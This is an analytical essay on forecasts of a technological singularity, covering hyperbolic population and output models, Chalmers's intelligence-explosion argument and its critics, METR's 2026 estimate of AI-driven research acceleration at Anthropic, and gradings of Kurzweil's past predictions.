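### The forecast for 13 November 2026

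That date comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science* by three members of an electrical engineering department. Animals compete for food and space, so their populations usually grow more slowly as they get larger. The paper suggested that people differ because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size. If N is the number of people,

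dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

When k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The solution is N = K/(t0 − t)^k, which becomes infinite at the date t0. The three engineers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the constants that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of this curve. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, but the margin of error on t0 was 5.5 years either way, so the data were not precise enough to identify that Friday. The growth rate at any time is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until t0.

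| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion | infinite |

The last population figure is extrapolated from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025), which gives 7.79 billion for 2020 and growth of about 75 million a year after that.

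World population stayed ahead of the formula for more than thirty years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* piece, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. By then the growth rate had already fallen below the forecast. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), it peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. The formula called for 2.5 percent in 1987, a rate the world had never reached. Total population still looked on track because the fast growth of the 1960s had put it ahead.

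The growth curve stopped fitting the data because people stopped having larger families as they grew richer. For most of history, according to Roodman, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people but little change in living standards. In the past century or so, living standards have risen while women in most of the world have had fewer children.

A forecast that held growth constant at 1.5 percent a year, the formula's own rate for 1960, would have been much more accurate for 2020. It would have given 5.4 billion people for 2000, which is about as far off as the formula's figure, and 7.3 billion for 2020, which misses by half a billion compared with the formula's 19 billion.

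The paper's date is conditional. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity on that day "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", and its last section proposes a way to prevent this, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just over two children. World fertility has since fallen close to that level without one. In 1962 the three engineers published a follow-up on the difference between projections and forecasts. Newspapers and magazines had been less careful. A 1960 Science News headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*, left out the condition.

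Elsewhere in the paper, von Foerster and colleagues were bolder, writing that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and concluding "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. They were joking about the Friday, but they seem to have believed that the trend would continue unless people deliberately stopped it.

### Roodman's model of world output

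If new ideas now raise incomes more than they raise birth rates, economic output may be a better measure of human progress than population. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. The early figures are mainly population estimates multiplied by a near-subsistence income.

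Without its random part, the model for output y is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B) + δ · y

Here, s reflects investment, δ is a very small rate of depreciation, and B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B were zero, growth would be exponential. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

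He then adds a random shock at every moment, using mathematics that economists developed for pricing stock options, so the model yields many possible histories. In one simulation the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, as if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years earlier. In others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE.

Roodman hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a 1 in 10^69 chance that output never reaches infinity. The median date for reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The odds and the range are valid only if the equation is right.

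The equation has some basis in economics. An economy that doubles its workers, machines and skills can produce twice as much. If it also doubles its technology, meaning how much it gets out of the same inputs, it produces four times as much. When people reinvest that larger output at the same rates, every input, including technology, triples in the next generation and output grows ninefold. The standard growth models of the 1950s avoided this runaway growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does.

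Recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to data from before a given year, then checking where that year's output fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than earlier history implied. In all four test years since 1990, output was low in the range. Without the shocks and depreciation, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate in year t of 1/(B · (2047 − t)), or 6.5 percent for 2019 and 8.6 percent for 2026. Bellina and colleagues put actual growth in 2019–22 at about 3 percent a year.

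The date also changes as new data arrive. When Roodman ends his series in 2000, the median date for the explosion is 2031. With data up to 2019, it is 2047. Adding 19 years of data moved the forecast 16 years later, so the explosion was still almost as far away.

### Dates from the history of the universe

Big History is a school of research that treats the cosmos, life and human society as one continuous story. Some of its members have fitted hyperbolas to lists of milestones, including the Modis list that Kurzweil used. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) calculates the number of milestones per year as one divided by the gap between neighbouring milestones. The formula 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year, accounts for 99.89 percent of the variation in this rate and reaches infinity in 2029. A similar method gives 2027 for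 a separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov, which has 20 transitions from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc.

The two lists share many events, such as the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion and the invention of agriculture, so their similar dates do not independently confirm each other. The near-perfect fit is also weak evidence for the date, because moving the singularity by 20 years changes its distance from the fall of Rome by less than 1.5 percent and its distance from the first mammals by practically nothing. In the version of the Modis list that Bellina and colleagues use, only five of the 27 milestones are more recent than the fall of Rome, so the date depends almost entirely on those five. They are also the most exposed to the bias towards the present that affects Kurzweil's milestone chart.

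Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and got 2058 for the Modis list, with an error of 17.8 years, and 2016 for Panov's, with an error of 2.9 years. Panov's own earlier date was 2004. In their fit to the Modis list, the singularity date is the date of the milestone that opens the last gap plus 1.95 times the length of that gap. They date the milestone to 1970 and put the gap at 45 years, so the singularity comes 88 years later, in 2058. A gap of 35 years would move the date to 2038.

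The 1970 milestone looks misdated, because it covers the structure of DNA, the transistor and the start of the Cold War, which all date from around 1950. The list appears to give dates as years before 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted back from 2020. Correcting this would also move their date from 2058 to about 2038.

### Why the dates disagree

If N = C/(t0 − t), then 1/N = (t0 − t)/C. A graph of 1/N against time is therefore a straight line that falls to zero at t0, and estimating the singular date means extending that line to the time axis. A small change in the slope can move the estimated date a long way.

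World population was roughly 1.6 billion in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 1950. A straight line through the reciprocals of these figures reaches zero, meaning infinite population, in 2039. Raising the 1900 figure by 5 percent moves the date to 2052, and lowering it by 5 percent moves it to 2028. The assumed error in one widely used database is 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700 and 75 percent for the year 1. Using many estimates helps less than it should because, as Roodman points out, historians of population have largely copied and adjusted each other's figures.

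The choice of period matters even more. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots 1/N and finds a straight line only between 1700 and 2000, which puts the singularity in 2030. In *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), Nielsen gives 2037 and writes that growth began to diverge from the curve around 1950. An earlier fit of his, in *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Growth* (2016), gave 2056.

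| Fit to world population | Data | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | year 1 to 1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Nielsen, 2017 | later part of the Common Era | 2037 |
| Nielsen, 2016 | estimates by the economist Angus Maddison | 2056 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 1000 to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
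| Roodman | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 ± 48 |

These dates span about 150 years, although they all describe the same quantity. The margins of error don't reflect this spread, because each one measures only how precisely the chosen data determine the chosen curve. The fit by Bellina and colleagues has the smallest margin, yet its date is 57 years away from the one in the 1960 paper. They forced their curve through the population of 2020, when growth had been slowing for half a century. Even so, the curve implies an increase of about 120 million people a year, which they describe as in line with the actual 75 million, although it is 60 percent higher.

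The 1960 paper gave a reason to expect more accurate predictions. It claimed that, with the population figures of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrank partly because the date was getting closer. The error was about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon. The engineers' own ten years was also about a seventh. The calculation also assumes that the 2026 date is correct, since it measures every earlier estimate against it.

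Bellina and colleagues also object that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. In a model that moves forward in one-year steps, population grows by a finite amount at each step and never becomes infinite. This is correct, but it doesn't help much with milestones, because there they move forward one milestone at a time instead of one year. They forecast the next two milestones for 2045 and 2065, which takes them past their singularity date of 2058. But each gap between milestones in this calculation is about a third shorter than the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total. If they had continued, they would have reached infinitely many milestones by about 2103.

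### What an infinity in a model can mean

When an equation gives an infinite value on a set date, the simplest interpretation is that it stops applying before then. For population this was certain in advance, because from the end of 2024 the 1960 formula gives growth of more than 50 percent a year, which would require every woman and girl on earth, including newborns, to have a baby every year. The equation failed more than half a century earlier, for a different reason.

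Three kinds of evidence would support this reading: growth that leaves the curve and stays off it, a predicted date of infinity that moves later as data accumulate, and a known cause. The population forecast has all three. World output has shown the first two for decades, and its slowdown has a plausible cause. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth accelerated for 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology could all build up together, and that the fall in birth rates helps explain why income per person in leading economies has since grown at a steady rate. Roodman is less sure that the acceleration is over. Some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, and this one may be a pause of a century or so.

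Another view is that an infinity marks a coming change of regime. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted both population and output and got 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret this date as a transition to qualitatively new behaviour. Similarly, in physics, an equation for water can break down at its boiling point. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, takes a similar view of his milestone curve. He expects the pace of global evolution to start slowing around the singular date, and sees no reason to expect the enormous acceleration that Kurzweil predicts from much the same milestones.

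But the equation contains nothing that could cause the change. Bellina and colleagues point out that these models leave out limits such as resources, so the singular date is practically unrelated to when a limit will take effect. World population did change regime, but in 1968, 58 years before the singular date. This reading is also too easy to confirm if either a slowdown or a takeoff counts. Its proponents would have to say beforehand what will change, in which direction and how close to the date. Korotayev does name a direction, but milestones now come decades apart, so it could take most of the century to find out whether the gaps are getting longer.

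The third possibility is that growth speeds up enormously but stops short of infinity. Roodman thinks the projection is best taken as a sign of direction, and considers AI the most likely cause if an economic explosion happens. This could be tested fairly soon against world output, which doubled between 2000 and 2019. It would double again by about 2028 on a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, but not until about 2042 at 3 percent a year. Several successive doublings, each faster than the last, would be strong evidence of such a speed-up, though a single boom year would prove little.

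Accelerating growth can lead to a collapse as well as a boom. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, the takeoff used them up and output fell to zero soon afterwards. He does not offer this as a forecast, and the simulated people never change their behaviour in response to the shortage.

Accelerating growth would not show that a curve reaches infinity on a set date. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, compares two equations for an AI system of level A that improves itself. If its relative growth rate is proportional to A, the level becomes infinite on a set date. If the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of A, the level follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, and never becomes infinite. Kendiukhov notes that either equation fits the present growth trend with a suitable constant,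 so the trend cannot show which is right. Telling them apart requires evidence of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

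## Whether self-improving AI gives the forecast a better basis

A curve fitted to past growth doesn't explain why the growth would continue. The idea of an intelligence explosion offers a reason, which is that AI that is good at AI research would produce AI that is even better at it. Someone who could measure the parts of that process, such as how much research it takes to improve AI and how much of that research AI can do, might predict a break in the trend that extending the curve would miss.

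### Chalmers's argument

Good sketched the process in a few sentences in 1965. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the sketch into an argument with separate premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

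1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The three premises together imply that there will be AI++. Chalmers supports the first by arguing that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate, and that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because evolution did so without foresight. The second premise assumes that engineers can slightly improve whatever method produces AI. Training a neural network meets this condition because a company can add data and computing power, whereas having children produces human-level intelligence but offers no way to go beyond it. The third premise is that a machine more intelligent than its designers can design a better machine than they could, and that this repeats in every generation.

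Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent machines. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination (those who could take the next step don't want to) and active prevention. He also allows "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument could be sound even if Kurzweil's date were wrong by a century.

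The argument depends most on its third premise, which requires that the gains not shrink. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the twenty-fifth is about eleven times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never reaches 22 percent, however many generations follow. Chalmers thinks shrinking gains are unlikely. He argues that small differences in ability between people lead to large differences in what they design, and he compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing of importance. But Turing's example shows only that talent matters a great deal at one moment in the history of a science, not what happens when successive designers of growing talent work through the same field and the easy discoveries are gone.

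Chalmers also describes a faster route, a "speed explosion". Suppose engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems that run on those computers then take over the engineering. After the first doubling they think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then six months, so growth is hyperbolic and speed becomes infinite after four years. This assumes that thinking is the only slow part of making a faster chip, but building the factory also takes time.

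### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad answers Chalmers in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

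His first objection to those assumptions is that good ideas become harder to find. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a field's rate of progress by its number of researchers. Keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. Each generation of self-improving AI would therefore face a harder problem than the one before.

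Each generation of AI would face harder research problems, but it would also bring more research capacity to them. Self-improvement accelerates if capacity grows faster than difficulty, and Bloom and colleagues' own figures show that this can happen. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If the chips had been doing the research, each doubling of effort would have led to about five doublings of research capacity.

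Thorstad's next objection is about bottlenecks. Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that take a day each, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project now takes one day instead of ten, and further improvement in those nine tasks won't shorten it. In AI research, the bottleneck is often the experiment. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, which takes time and chips no matter how quickly they came up with the idea. The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments, since they can test an idea on a small model, stop a failing run early or choose a more promising idea. Economists have started to estimate how much this helps.

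Physical limits are a weaker objection, at least to an explosion that stops somewhere, because growth could still be fast until it reaches them. Transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms, and data centres need electricity and capital. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence at a tiny fraction of the energy that present systems use.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess, Go and weather prediction, programmers have needed exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. This pattern depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. A 400-point lead in chess rating means that a player's expected score is ten times the opponent's, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.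 Intelligence has no natural unit, as the trouble with a "millionfold" expansion showed, so nobody can settle whether it grows linearly or exponentially without first choosing one. The useful unit for an intelligence explosion is how much AI research a system gets done.

### How one number decides the outcome

With that unit, most of the dispute comes down to returns to research, r, which is how many times a technology's performance doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. Let I be the cumulative research effort on AI software, with I = 1 at the moment when AI takes over all of the work. Performance is then proportional to I^r. If the supply of computer chips is fixed and AI systems do research at a speed proportional to their performance, then

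dI/dt = I^r

One unit of time is how long it would take, at the starting speed, to do as much research as everyone had done up to that point. Kurzweil's plain exponential follows from an equation of this form only if r is exactly 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of research takes 13 percent less time than the one before. For any r other than 1, the solution is

I = [1 − (r − 1) · t]^(−1/(r − 1))

When r is above 1, this reaches infinity at t = 1/(r − 1). When r is 0.9, it becomes (1 + 0.1 · t)^10, which is finite at every date.

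| Time units | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 29 | 55 | 165 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite | |

An error of 0.1 in r moves the infinity from 5 time units to 10, and a further error of a little over 0.1 removes it. After one time unit, the columns are still too close for rough data to distinguish them.

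In the column for r = 0.9, growth slows from the start, yet cumulative research still increases a thousandfold in ten units. So even if Thorstad is right that returns diminish too fast for a runaway, AI could still transform human affairs before anyone noticed the slowdown.

### Estimates of r

The figures for computer chips imply an r of about 5, since 21 doublings of performance came from four doublings of research. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole US economy imply an r of about one third. Neither figure measures AI software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to estimate r for software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records. Epoch AI's work on other kinds of software, including computer vision, has produced estimates above 1, with wide margins of error.

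In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI programs while the stock of chips stays the same. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They assumed that full automation would at first speed up software progress between 2 and 32 times. They also assumed that r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, would start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall as the software approached its limits. In about 60 percent of their simulations, more than three years of AI progress took less than one year, and in about 20 percent, more than ten years of progress did.

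These percentages are uncertain because the inputs are. The simple equation reaches infinity after 0.4 time units if r is 3.6, after 5 if r is 1.2, and never if r is 0.4. Davidson and Houlden avoid infinity by including a ceiling, but they have to guess how far away it is. The calculation also starts on the day AI can do all AI research, so it estimates how fast progress might be from then on but not when that day will come.

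The forecast also depends on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold the AI researchers back. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips. If it is near zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, so adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing.

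The basic version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. A second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so a given number of chips supports fewer experiments each year. This lowered the estimate to about zero, which would prevent an explosion. Data from the same four companies over the same ten years can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are informative about large models.

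### Measurements of AI research in 2026

Since then, companies have handed much more of the research to AI, and METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the effect at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to two and a half full-time people, who interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

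The main published measurement uses an index that combines scores on many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That would mean about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. That figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was, or because competitors tune their models more closely to the tests.

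Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

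A faster pace could have causes other than AI. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures around 2024, which seems to have come from reasoning models, trained in a new way to work through a problem before answering. People invented that training method, and it raised the pace without any feedback loop. METR thinks factors unrelated to AI probably also contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

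Outsiders can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors move faster. The omissions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which anyone would need to calculate r. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is direct evidence against one of Thorstad's objections, but readers can't verify it.

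If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

- Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If both used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
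- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't grown any faster, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
- Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more help each month. Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten times.

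METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees' estimates were as high as twelve times. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ over the assumption in the second step. If progress required researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, speeding up the researchers alone could not have doubled its pace. So if METR has correctly measured the acceleration and its cause, the strictest version of the bottleneck objection fails for the amount of automation reached so far. However, more chips for experiments could have contributed to the acceleration, and a bottleneck may still appear at ten times the old pace.

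A discussion of a model by METR's Thomas Kwa gives a simple example of this. If programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work has to keep pace with the code, then infinitely fast coding can at most double their output. A company in that position would see its output accelerate impressively at first and then level off.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how much the company's researchers use AI agents, what they use them for and what comes out, shows that automation is advancing unevenly. In October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished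 models. The tasks they fail at could be the tenth task in the ten-day project. The failures also make it hard to say when Chalmers's AI or AI+ has arrived, since the same system can be better than most people at one part of a job and useless at another.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to attack forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Many such forecasts extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete in tests. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, lengths based on test scores are 33 times those OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times those Google observes. He also finds that the gap is widening, with OpenAI's internal figure growing much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This matters for forecasts of growth because a constant gap would have left the slope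 unchanged. METR's estimate also relies on test scores, and METR warns that the link to broader abilities is uncertain.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly explains the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on 10 November it said it had met it. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The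 announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds little to METR's measurement.

### Signs in the wider economy

A technological singularity has to transform human affairs, and faster progress inside a few companies is only a first step towards that. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes tests for the next steps. In his model, growth takes off if computers can easily replace other inputs to production, so that the economy comes to be mostly the part that improves fastest. Before this happened, productivity growth should speed up, a larger share of income should go to the owners of capital, the price of capital goods should fall faster, and information technology should make up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests were negative, and the trends that did fit the model were so slow that a singularity would be about a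 century away.

Nordhaus's data end before the current AI systems, so the tests need repeating. Productivity, at least, hasn't taken off. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. This rules out a general economic explosion in progress, but it can't refute METR's finding, because AI companies employ a tiny part of the workforce and other businesses need time to reorganise around a new tool.

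In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) sees a longer-lasting reason for the gap. In October he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he thought it already contained the analysis that the current debate needs. He argued that people whose lives revolve around computers see very rapid progress, while progress in transport and much else has become very slow. He had waited six weeks for the book to arrive from America by post, as his great-grandfather would have done, although he could have downloaded many other books in minutes.

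The effect of such uneven progress on the whole economy depends on the elasticity of demand, which Quiggin discusses last. This is the percentage by which purchases rise when a price falls by 1 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, with an elasticity of 1, buyers would purchase 13 times as much and spend the same amount as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would purchase 3.6 times as much, and their spending would drop by 72 percent in a year. AI would then become very useful but make up only a tiny share of the economy, as happened with artificial light. With an elasticity of 1.2, spending would rise by two thirds, and AI's share of the economy would increase until economic growth consisted almost entirely of growth in AI.

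Spending on AI is rising steeply, which suggests an elasticity above 1, although buyers are also paying for abilities that nobody sold a year ago. The elasticity could fall later, because a company that can get any amount of legal advice for almost nothing will still want a limited amount and will spend its money on whatever remains scarce. This argument would fail if AI and robots could also supply the scarce things, as Kurzweil's forecast assumes they will.

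### From an acceleration to a date

According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz quotes another extrapolation, by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which AI leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the speed-up will keep growing.

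METR's published figures can't establish this. The ratio of 1.9 compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. On an index of this type, steady exponential progress appears roughly as a straight line, so a line that becomes twice as steep means the doubling time has halved once. Hyperbolic growth would require the doubling time to keep shrinking. An r of 0.9 could also produce the observed jump, because handing work to AI sharply raises research effort whatever r is, and diminishing returns slow progress only afterwards. Several more years of measurements, published alongside the research inputs, would help distinguish the two cases. A second halving of the doubling time, without a matching increase in chips, would be hard to reconcile with an r below 1.

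Even a firm finding that r is above 1 would leave the date very uncertain. If AI took over all AI research at the end of 2026 and one time unit in the equation lasted two years, an r of 1.2 would put the infinity at the end of 2036, and an r of 1.05 would put it at the end of 2066. A date of 2045 would require an r of about 1.11. Published estimates of r for software range from below 1 to well above it.

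## The record of past forecasts

A forecaster's record on other questions matters more when the arguments for a date leave it this uncertain. Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions to check his record. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two years have passed. Graders have put the book's success rate between 3 and 94 percent.

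### Gradings of Kurzweil's 1999 book

Kurzweil has graded his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven that seemed wrong, and Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. He called 89 of them entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. The science journalist John Rennie, who describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, calculates that the two groups together make up 94.4 percent. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions in the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and gave his success rate as 86 percent.

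Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated statements in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Of their 531 ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, did not use a random order and gave harsher ratings, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

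A follow-up in 2020 covered the book's predictions for 2019. Its 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Half the ratings were "false" and 15 percent "weakly false", while 24 percent were true or weakly true. In the harshest grading, which used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions from several of his books, 4 of 59 predictions passed.

| Grader | Predictions | Counted as right |
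|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% |
| Strict grading of Wikipedia's list | 59 for various years | 7% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Graders counted 108, 147 or 172 predictions in the same pages of Kurzweil's book, depending on where they split the sentences. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treats this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That makes Kurzweil half right, although only the false half would have told a reader in 1999 anything new. Armstrong had also graded ten predictions himself and found five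 of them true to some extent. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, estimated that 10 to 20 percent were true.

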